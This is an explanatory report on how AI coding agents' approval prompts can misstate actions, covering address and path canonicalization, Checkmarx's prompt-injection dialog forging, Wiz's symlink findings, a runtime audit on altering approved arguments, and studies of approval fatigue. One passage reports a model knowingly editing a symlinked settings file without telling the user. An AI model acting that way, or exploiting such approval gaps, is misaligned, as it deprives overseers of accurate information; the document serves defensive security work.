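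If the approval software follows one standard and the tool that fetches the page follows the other, the prompt may show a destination that the tool doesn't contact. The simplest fix is for both to use the same parser. A better one is to pass the parsed record to the tool, so that nothing has to parse the text again. Berners-Lee similarly advises that a filter should convert short numerical addresses to numbers and compare those, since many programs accept forms that the syntax forbids.

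The URL Standard also covers how to display an address when a person has to make a security or trust decision. Browsers should start from the fixed written form and then simplify it. The draft of this advice that Stark (2019) and van Kesteren (2019) discussed explains how:

- Show only the host where users need to tell it apart from the path. A browser can go further and show only the registrable domain, the part that somebody registers, such as example.com in reports.example.com.
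- Leave out any username or password. These come before the host, separated from it by an @ sign, so a company's name used as a username looks like the destination.
- If the host is too long, cut it from the left. Its right-hand end identifies the owner, and a name that starts with a familiar company may end in a stranger's domain.
- If the path is visible, decode its percent codes for readability, except where the decoded character would be invisible.
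- Lay out the whole address from left to right, even if it contains Arabic or Hebrew.

The username problem is still unresolved. Cancellieri (2026) raised it again with a web security group in April, noting that some browsers silently drop the username before making the request.

Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* recommend the canonical form in nearly all cases. For example, `https://ExAmPle.com:443/one/%2e./Tw%2fo/` becomes `https://example.com/Tw%2fo/`. The conversion puts the host in lowercase and removes the default https port. It also removes the folder "one", because the encoded dot and the plain dot after it together mean "one level up". The guidelines advise developers to use a library that security specialists have reviewed instead of writing the conversion themselves, because mistakes are common and can be serious. They also recommend keeping spaces and invisible characters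 encoded, since unencoded ones can push the real host out of view.

Simplifying an address, unlike canonicalizing it, deliberately makes different addresses look the same. Outvi V (2021) asked WHATWG to delete or change the passage that lets browsers drop a leading "www". There is good reason to question that passage, because example.com and www.example.com are separate names that their owner can point at different computers. The URL Standard also warns that registrable domains are not a firm security boundary, because programs determine them from a list that varies between programs.

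An approval prompt that showed only a URL's host would often hide too much. People mostly look at a browser's address bar to see whose site they are on, but someone approving an agent's request also needs to know what the agent is about to send. The URL's path and query can contain instructions to the server or text from the user's files. The prompt should show the host most prominently, but it must also make the rest of the URL available.

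### Why a path depends on the file system

File paths use the same dots as web addresses, but file systems interpret them differently. RFC 3986 treats the dots in web addresses purely as text. Its procedure moves the segments of a path one by one from an input to an output, dropping any single dot. When it reaches two dots, it drops them and deletes the last segment of the output. In one of the RFC's examples, `/a/b/c/./../../g` becomes `/a/g`.

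A folder name in a path may be a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. Suppose `/home/ana/latest` links to `/archive/2026`, and an agent tries to open `/home/ana/latest/../report.txt`. Simplifying the path as text gives `/home/ana/report.txt`. Linux and macOS follow the link first and then go up one level, so they open `/archive/report.txt`. An approval prompt that showed the simplified path would name the wrong file.

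Software should have the operating system resolve the path, including all its links. For a file that doesn't exist yet, it can resolve the folder and add the new name. Even a fully resolved path isn't always unique, because many file systems allow hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. Neither name redirects to the other, so resolving them still gives two different paths. To detect this, software has to compare the numbers the file system uses to identify files.

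A rule about folders can also match the wrong files if it compares paths character by character. "/foobar" begins with "/foo", but the file foobar is not inside the folder foo. WHATWG gives this example for web addresses and compares whole segments instead, which works equally well for resolved file paths.

Systems also differ in how they treat letter case. By default, Windows and macOS treat Report.txt and report.txt as one file, while Linux treats them as two. The rule can vary within a single computer, since an external drive or an individual folder may have its own setting. Which capital matches which lowercase letter can also depend on the language. In Turkish, the capital of i is İ, and the lowercase of I is ı.

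Accented letters raise the problem that the first section described with the two spellings of é. Unicode's rules for it are in Unicode Standard Annex 15, which defines four normalization forms:

| Form | é becomes | ² becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | e followed by an accent | ² |
| NFC | a single é | ² |
| NFKD | e followed by an accent | 2 |
| NFKC | a single é | 2 |

NFD splits letters from their accents and puts multiple accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then recombines them where it can. Both are canonical forms, as defined above, for what Unicode calls canonical equivalence. NFKD and NFKC, where the K stands for compatibility, also replace variants such as superscripts and ligatures with ordinary characters. They are also idempotent, but they turn more distinct strings into the same one. For example, NFKC changes "10²" to "102". This is useful for searches that should ignore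 such differences, but it would make an approval prompt show the wrong file name.

Software also has to normalize the finished text, because joining two normalized pieces can produce text that isn't normalized. For example, one piece can end in e and the next can start with a combining acute accent. Each piece is in NFC separately, but once they are joined, NFC requires the single character é.

As the first section noted, whether to normalize file names at all depends on the computer. The file system on current Macs treats both spellings of é as the same name, but common Linux file systems can hold two files called résumé side by side. If approval software normalized names on such a system, it could show one file and authorize a change to the other. The function $c$ for paths therefore needs more than the path. It depends on the file system $F$ and the time $t$:

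$$x \sim_{F,t} y \iff c_{F,t}(x) = c_{F,t}(y)$$

Links and folders can change between the check and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In ordinary software the gap may last a fraction of a second, but an approval prompt can wait for minutes or hours while the person is away. During that time, another program or another action by the same agent may redirect a link in the path. The approved path then leads to a different file or folder, even though the prompt was accurate when it appeared.

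One defence is to open the file before the check, ask the operating system which file it has opened, and then read or write through that same open connection. Redirecting the path afterwards doesn't change which file is used. If the software can't keep the file open that long, it can resolve the path again just before acting and ask for a new approval if the result has changed. The path could still be redirected in the short gap between this second check and the action, unless the operating system can refuse to follow links as it opens the file. Neither method prevents the file's contents from changing, so an approval that depends on them also needs to include their fingerprint.

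File systems give special meanings to certain characters and device names. Berners-Lee warns that merely testing whether such a name exists can make a computer pause or run unrelated functions. No general standard can list all these characters and names, so developers have to learn the rules of each system their software will use.

### Decoding before checking, and only once

A rule that looks for a forbidden folder name will miss it if some of the letters are written as percent codes and the software decodes them only after the check. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists the mistake of validating input before converting it to a standard form as CWE-180. The software should convert the input first and then validate it. The same applies to Unicode text. If a program applies one of Unicode's compatibility normalization forms after the check, an unusual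 character that passed can turn into punctuation with a special meaning.

Berners-Lee requires software to split an address into its parts, decode each part, and only then check it. Decoding the whole address before splitting it would be wrong because it can change the path. In Chromium's example, the path contains the segment `Tw%2fo`, where %2f is the code for a slash. Decoding after the split gives a single segment containing a slash, whereas decoding before the split would give two segments, "Tw" and "o".

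Decoding the same text twice is also an error, listed as CWE-174. Suppose a file is named `sales%20data.txt`, with a literal percent sign. In a web address, the percent sign is written as %25, so the name becomes `sales%2520data.txt`. Decoding once gives the correct name. Decoding again turns %20 into a space and gives `sales data.txt`, which may be a different file. If the checking software decodes once and the executing software decodes twice, the approver sees `sales%20data.txt` but the action affects `sales data.txt`.

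Percent-decoding doesn't meet the definition of a canonical form because it isn't idempotent. A second pass can change the result. Repeating it until nothing changes would make it idempotent, but would also merge the two sales files. The second rung of RFC 3986's ladder avoids both problems by decoding only characters that never need to be encoded. The percent sign isn't one of them, so %25 stays as it is and a second pass changes nothing.

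"Decode fully" therefore means undoing each layer of encoding once, in the order the executing software uses. For example, a web address inside a Base64-encoded JSON record has three layers, so the Base64, JSON and URL decoders should each run once, in that order. The check, the prompt and the action should then all use the fully decoded value. If the tool accepts only encoded text, the software can re-encode the checked value instead of passing on the original.

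### Commands and the limit of checking

Commands are harder to interpret than addresses or paths because they can contain instructions. Many agents run them through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell splits the text at spaces, replaces variables with their values, expands patterns into lists of matching files, and can pass the output of one command to another. The same text can therefore do different things in different folders or at different times. For instance, a command to delete every file ending in .tmp deletes whichever files match when it runs.

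The alternative is to give the operating system a program and a list of arguments directly. Suppose an agent wants to copy a file called `Q3 report.txt`. In a shell command without quotation marks, the space splits the name, and the copying program looks for two files, `Q3` and `report.txt`. In an argument list, the name is one item, so the program receives it intact. An approval prompt can show each item separately, which lets the approver see where each argument begins and ends.

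Argument lists remove only the shell's interpretation. The program still interprets its own arguments, and if it is a shell or runs another programming language, one argument can be an entire script. A bare program name doesn't determine which file will run, because the system searches for it in a series of folders. On Windows, a program receives its arguments as one line of text. Each program splits that line itself, and different programs may use different rules.

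No software can reduce every program to a canonical form that shows what it does, so none can do this for every command. Comparing such forms would reveal whether any two programs do the same thing, and no program can always decide that. Suppose a program $D$ could. Take any program $P$ that only calculates, and build two more. $Q$ runs $P$, discards its output and then prints "done". $R$ just prints "done". $Q$ and $R$ do the same thing if $P$ eventually stops, but not if $P$ runs forever, because then $Q$ never prints anything. $D$ could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

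No program can compute a canonical form for programs either, because no program can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Fortnow and Grochow cite a result of Blass and Gurevich that, if computing time is no concern, an equivalence has a computable canonical form exactly when a program can decide it. A program that can compute a canonical form $c$ can decide whether $x$ and $y$ are equivalent by comparing $c(x)$ and $c(y)$. Conversely, a program that can decide equivalence can compute $c(x)$ by searching all possible texts, shortest first, for the first one equivalent to $x$. The search always ends because $x$ is equivalent to itself.

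Real computers have finite memory, so software could in principle trace every state a program can reach, but a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible states, far too many to go through. Even much simpler cases are difficult. Fortnow and Grochow note that deciding whether two logical formulas always give the same answer is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual commands are easy to understand. Software can recognise a plain request to copy one file to another, resolve both paths and show them. For a command it can't analyse, it needs Masinter's third answer, and the prompt should mark the action uninspectable, as Weng recommends. The software can still bind an approval to that action by treating two commands as the same only if they have identical arguments, run the same program file in the same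 folder, and use the same settings and scripts. The approver will sometimes have to answer again for a harmless variation, but a saved approval won't extend to a command that differs in any of these respects.

Developers can also avoid the problem by giving agents narrower tools. A call to `send_email` has a fixed set of fields, so software can sort the recipients, resolve the attachment's path and compare the other fields exactly. A shell script may send the same email, but the software that checks the script may be unable to detect that.

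## Have real agents' approval prompts misstated the action?

Yes, security researchers have demonstrated this in several widely used coding agents, though their reports describe tests rather than attacks on real users. In 2025, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* showed that an attacker could shape the wording of a coding agent's approval prompt through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to change what it does. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that approval prompts in several of six coding assistants named a harmless project file when the write went to a sensitive file elsewhere.

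In the first case, an outsider could influence the text the approver read. In the second, the prompt correctly showed the path from the tool call, but the path was a symbolic link, so the operating system would open a different file.

### How the companies responded

Checkmarx, a software security company, reported two weaknesses in Claude Code to Anthropic in late August 2025 and published the attack technique in September, according to Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025). Anthropic acknowledged both reports but classified them as "Informative", a label for reports a company doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the weaknesses fell outside its threat model, the attacks a product is supposed to withstand.

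Microsoft closed a related report about Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, in November 2025 without a fix. Its security team told Checkmarx that the behaviour required several unusual user actions, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. The team also assumed that people review and trust the code they choose to run. Microsoft had a good case, because the injected formatting took effect only after the user had answered the prompt. Checkmarx agreed that this demonstration added no risk.

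The Claude Code finding was more serious because it affected what the user read before answering. One weak point was the short description shown with a command. Checkmarx advised developers to generate this description from the finished prompt so that it reflects what will run. A current example in Anthropic's documentation still pairs the description "Run the test suite" with the literal command `npm test`. An approver can easily compare the two when the command is this short, but may be tempted to read only the description when the command is long.

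Wiz, a cloud security company, reported its findings to the six vendors in February and March 2026. Three of the products showed a misleading prompt before writing. The others wrote before showing a prompt or never showed one.

| Product | What the user saw, according to Wiz | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the harmless file | Declined to call it a vulnerability |
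| Cursor | A diff naming the harmless file | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt showing the link's own path | Fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the write | Fixed on 27 May |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

According to Wiz's timeline, Amazon, Google and Cursor each took 12 to 14 weeks to release a fix. The AWS bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) confirms that version 1.69.0 of the language server behind Amazon Q's coding help fixes the problem.

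The public vulnerability records contain little evidence about misleading prompts. Wiz classified the display problem as CWE-451, the Common Weakness Enumeration's category for interfaces that misrepresent critical information. But OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the Amazon flaw under CWE-61, a category for following symbolic links. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) also uses a link category, CWE-59, and describes Cursor writing outside the project without approval. In Wiz's account, however, the user approved the edit after seeing the wrong file name. The records confirm that Amazon and Cursor had flaws in how they handled links, but the evidence about the prompts comes from Wiz's tests and screenshots. In the Cursor record, an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation as of 25 June.

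Anthropic closed Wiz's report as "Informative" a day after receiving it. Wiz found that Claude Code from version 2.1.173 onward resolves links and warns users before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic replied on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. But Wiz's table lists the later version 2.1.42 as the one with the problem. Both accounts can be true only if the February warning did not appear in the case Wiz tested.

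Another security company had reported a related weakness in May, in the command-line versions of several coding agents. According to Adversa AI's *SymJack*, Anthropic rejected that report too but then changed its approval step to show the real path, while Google and Cursor declined it. Google and Cursor still fixed the products that Wiz tested at around the same time, so their responses don't suggest a settled view that dealing with such prompts is the user's responsibility.

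Anthropic's correction may also be incomplete. In November, 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, that Claude Code's command-line version showed the true target but its extension for the VS Code editor did not. A security researcher said the problem remained in version 2.1.322 of the extension, which has more than 30 million installations. The researcher advised that, until Anthropic changes the prompt, users should resolve the displayed path in a terminal before approving a request and refuse it if the result lies outside the project. Many users may never see this prompt because a classifier now reviews most actions by default.

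### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. In its reply to Wiz, Anthropic relied on that answer and on the user's later approval of the edit. On this view, a user who trusted the folder and approved the edit is responsible for the result, even if the folder contains a malicious link. Anthropic similarly tells users in its documentation that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approving them.

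A practical argument for this position is that a software project can usually run its own programs on a developer's computer, for example when the developer builds or tests it. Someone who trusts a malicious project is therefore already in danger, and a more accurate file path in one prompt would not make the project safe.

Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information, and that a user who sees the name of a settings file cannot decide whether to allow a change to their login keys. It describes the dispute as an open design question, but adds that most vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it. In Wiz's own table, only three of the six vendors had done so. One of the three was Google, which owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes.

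Claude Code's permission rules support Wiz's side. According to Anthropic, when a user approves actions manually, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. Trusting that folder therefore does not authorize writes elsewhere. If the prompt shows only a path inside the folder, the user cannot know that they are being asked to approve a write outside it.

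The researcher in 송's report raised a similar objection, asking why the extension prompts users about links in a folder if trusting the folder also means trusting every link in it. According to the researcher, Anthropic answered that the prompt is a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displays are not part of the security control. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's instruction to review actions before approving them, because approvers can review only what the prompt displays unless they investigate every request themselves.

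A folder can also change after the user has trusted it. The researcher pointed out that if someone has taken over a colleague's account, a shared project can deliver a new link the next time the user syncs it. In some permission modes, the extension can rename files in the folder without asking. The user's original decision to trust the folder can't reasonably cover links that didn't exist yet.

A trust prompt can also omit a risk the user is accepting. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reported that Claude Code's trust dialog used to warn users when a downloaded project included MCP servers, which are programs that supply an agent with tools. The dialog also let users opt out. Version 2.1 removed the warning, so users now accept the same risk with less information.

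Unclear wording has counted as a vulnerability in Claude Code before. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* lists an advisory about an earlier trust dialog, which did not properly explain that proceeding would let the agent execute files in the folder without further confirmation. OSV's *Claude Code* (2025) records another vulnerability, in which versions before 1.0.120 could use a symbolic link to open a file that the user had explicitly put off limits.

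In the deny-rule flaw, the software broke a rule the user had set, while in Wiz's test, the disputed case, the user said yes. But the prompt in Wiz's test named a different file from the one at issue, so the user's approval isn't a good reason to treat the cases differently. Wiz therefore has the better argument about the prompt, even if Anthropic is right that no prompt can make a malicious project safe.

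### What the model had recognised

Wiz also published excerpts from the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes while deciding what to do. Claude Code's reasoning identified the supposed project file as a symbolic link to the Claude settings file, but the approval prompt displayed only a request to edit `project_settings.json`. Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link. Before changing the file, Augment noted in its chat that it was really a shell configuration file. Wiz attributes the same sentence to both Claude Code and Augment, so it may have misplaced a quotation. However, it gives a second quotation for Claude Code, and its main point doesn't depend on the repeated one.

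Wiz summed up the Claude Code case as "The agent knew. The user didn't." By that account, much of the fault lies in the software around the model. The model had identified the true target before the prompt appeared, and the software could have found it independently by querying the operating system. Instead, the code that built the prompt printed the path as written in the call.

Copying the model's reasoning into the prompt would be a poor fix because hostile text can influence that reasoning, just as it could influence the descriptions in Checkmarx's tests, and because a model may not notice a link.

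The model's behaviour was also a problem, because it had recognised that the file was not what its name suggested and edited it anyway. A careful human assistant would have stopped to mention this. But the excerpts don't show that the model tried to deceive anyone, and the surrounding software determined how the prompt displayed the file.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

An accurate prompt still fails to protect the user if a different action can run after the approval. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software developers use to run agents, for this problem. They wrote a test for each of nine runtimes and ran it in an isolated environment, with a simple stand-in for the language model so that the results did not depend on a model's choices. They read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because it needs a real model to run.

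The binding test checked whether an action's arguments could be changed after approval. A runtime failed if anyone able to use its documented function for resuming a paused task could change what ran. It partly passed if it blocked that route but someone with write access to the saved task could still make the change, and fully passed if it blocked both. Edits by the approver did not count against a runtime.

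They also tested whether one approval could permit more than one execution. The table gives the results for the eight runtimes whose binding they could measure.

| Runtime | Version | Binding | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen (code approval) | 0.7.5 | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partial | Partial |
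| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Fail | Partial |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI (check before each tool call) | 1.15.27 | Fail, low severity | Pass |

Three frameworks passed, one passed partially and four failed. The OpenAI library ties each call's identifier to one canonical record of its arguments and won't resume a call whose arguments don't match that record. AutoGen runs exactly the code the approver saw. But LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments the saved task contains when it resumes, and Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the calling program supplies. In CrewAI, one piece of the developer's code can alter a call after another piece has approved it.

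An attacker first needs access to the resume function, the saved task or the developer's code, so a failure here doesn't mean that a stranger can exploit every application built with the library. Kodathala and colleagues note that developers can close several of the gaps by letting only a trusted service resume tasks. But developers who use the default approval step may not realise they have to do this.

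The Agno result also shows that a published list of affected versions can be incomplete. An earlier report by Arun Kumar found the problem in versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. A team that upgraded just past the published range would still have been exposed.

In five runtimes, an approval permitted only one execution unless someone restored an older copy of the saved task, in which case the same approval let the action run again. Kodathala and colleagues attribute this to the approval itself having no expiry time or unique number. They also found no limit on pending requests in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure it. In five, a single model response could create 20 approval requests.

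The MCP library passed the binding test because it keeps a call's arguments on the server, but the question it shows the user could still be inaccurate. In a separate test of the library's feature for asking users questions, Kodathala and colleagues found that it forwards the server's message unchanged. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical requests, and both went through after an "accept" response. The MCP specification already tells developers to use a different method for sensitive interactions.

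Most of the runtimes that provide structured arguments leave the prompt's design to the developer. Only OpenClaw shipped an approval card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of what it shows. The card also hides secrets such as passwords, and OpenClaw ties an "allow always" decision to the call's resolved arguments and working folder. Kodathala and colleagues got these findings from reading the code, so they left them out of their counts of measured results.

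The audit did not run its manual test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. It therefore provides no evidence on whether these products, two of which appeared in Wiz's report, run exactly the action that a user approves.

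## Do people refuse a harmful action when the prompt states it plainly?

Mostly not, according to an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 to support making a classifier the default approver in Claude Code.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

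Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

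With this many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The table also suggests that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Blocking every command that the classifier caught or a tester refused would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

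Both percentages count only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers refused in the same sessions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier was better than constant questions, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

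### Would people take more care with their own files?

The testers had little to lose, because the projects weren't theirs. Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed laboratory studies of the warning a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity. In one, by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80% of participants using Firefox clicked past the warning. More than 40% of all participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they either felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of participants continued to a bank's website despite the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

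Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did on their own computers. In mid-2013, they collected data on more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
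| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six warnings most of the time, so people don't ignore every security message. But the malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, filled the whole page and carried a strong recommendation to leave. An approval prompt usually concerns a harmless action and carries no recommendation. It is more like Chrome's identity warning, which often resulted from a badly configured server and reappeared on every visit to the same site.

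The 13.6% may therefore understate how careful people are with their own projects, though the browser data can't show by how much. But ordinary work could also make them less careful. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of something else.

Anthropic, which commissioned the experiment, also had an interest in the result, since a low score for human review made its product change look safer. It reported the experiment in a product announcement that doesn't list the dangerous commands. The participants are "professional testers" in the announcement's text but developers in the caption of a chart that Willison described. This matters because someone who rarely uses a terminal may not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it carefully.

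### Which prompts people read in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data fit the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and attentive users would approve those too. The experiment is more informative because every tester saw a command that deserved a refusal.

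When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject an individual request. They probably read plans more closely because a plan comes before the work starts and explains in sentences what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work, often with a single line of code.

But rejecting a plan often has nothing to do with safety. Users may turn down a harmless plan because they want a different design, while they rarely have a reason to negotiate over a command that runs the tests. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that planning together with the agent was one of the main ways they supervised it. Some of the rejections behind the 39% figure are therefore attempts to steer the agent's work. The figure is good evidence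 that users engage with plans, but doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Many users have chosen to see fewer approval prompts or none. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules cover a program such as Python or Node, which can run any code, so in practice they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

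*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links this habit to real damage. It collects 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating a long record of approvals as a statement of what the user wants, because the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

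### How much fatigue explains

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. The testers' 5% is close to the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code users reject, so by then the testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones.

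Yet fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the low overall figure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If the same held in real use, users would still approve most dangerous commands in a product that asked only a few questions per session. Some testers may have already had a habit of clicking yes from using other software.

The drop from 17% to 5% could have a second cause. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers got past 50 prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as a session goes on, but leaves testing this to future research.

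The older browser data also contains evidence of fatigue. Chrome's most common identity warning, for an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the total, and users clicked past it 82% of the time. They clicked past the much rarer warning for expired certificates 57% of the time. About half of those who continued past the common warning did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue and recommend that designers limit how many warnings people see.

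Attention may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to have the largest drop in comments.

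Reviewers may instead have approved more of the agents' code because it improved, which would make the extra approvals sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and couldn't rule this out. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. The researchers favour habituation because comments dropped, but better code would also need fewer comments. Reviewing finished code is also slower than answering a permission prompt, so the study supports the idea of fatigue but didn't measure it for prompts.

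### A game in which people expected threats

People catch many more threats when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game published on the Scale X blog. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

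Much of this difference probably comes from what people expected. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their task was to find them. The testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones and thought they were there to write code. Wauters also cautions that threats are rare in daily work. Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary use in this respect, while the game better shows what people can recognise when they try.

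The kind of threat made a large difference:

| Kind of command | Threats missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs a script stored in the project under the name "analyze", so the command itself doesn't show what the script will do. The game displayed the script's contents in the history just above the prompt, but most players evidently didn't read or understand them. Players missed this command and two similar ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out. The commands also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that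 an approver needs the important facts in the prompt itself, not just somewhere on the screen.

The players also blocked many safe commands. They blocked a harmless change to a company's internal software source 59% of the time, and a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. At work, someone this suspicious would keep stopping the agent needlessly, and would probably soon relax or turn the prompts off.

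Players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end. Wauters suggests they may have been tired or rushing as time ran out.

### Prompts in plain language

Shell commands are hard to read, so people might refuse more often if the prompt used ordinary words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts that described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

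Participants who decided on every action approved the seven unrequested actions 40.3% of the time and the actions the task required 94.1% of the time, so they could often tell the two apart. Approval of the unrequested actions varied widely. Most participants (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but about 35% let it read their private messages and only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Without the phone call, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%.

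These results look far better than Anthropic's, but the studies differ in almost every respect. Yan's participants had no other work to do, finished in about 11 minutes and saw unrequested actions more than a third of the time. Approving some of those actions was also reasonable, unlike approving a clearly dangerous command, because a user may be glad of a $12 travel insurance policy they forgot to ask for.

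In a second group, a model approved eight required actions automatically, so participants answered 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the first group. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, at least in such a short session.

The prompt's content seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Many of the malicious requests looked harmless in isolation. For example, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor after copying data into it that the user wanted to keep private.

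| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Participants who saw the exact arguments approved fewer harmful requests than those who saw only a description, and each later version of the prompt lowered the rate further. The effect of the last version, which stated the consequence, is the least certain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

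Even with the best version of the prompt, participants approved some requests that obviously broke the user's instructions, for instance by sending something to a forbidden recipient. They approved 7 of 40 such requests when the prompt stated the consequence and 10 of 40 when it showed the log. People busy with other work would probably miss more, since the participants knew their job was to judge requests. Participants also took about twice as long to answer the more informative prompts as the short description, which is a serious burden for someone who sees dozens a day.

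### Why disguise needs a different test

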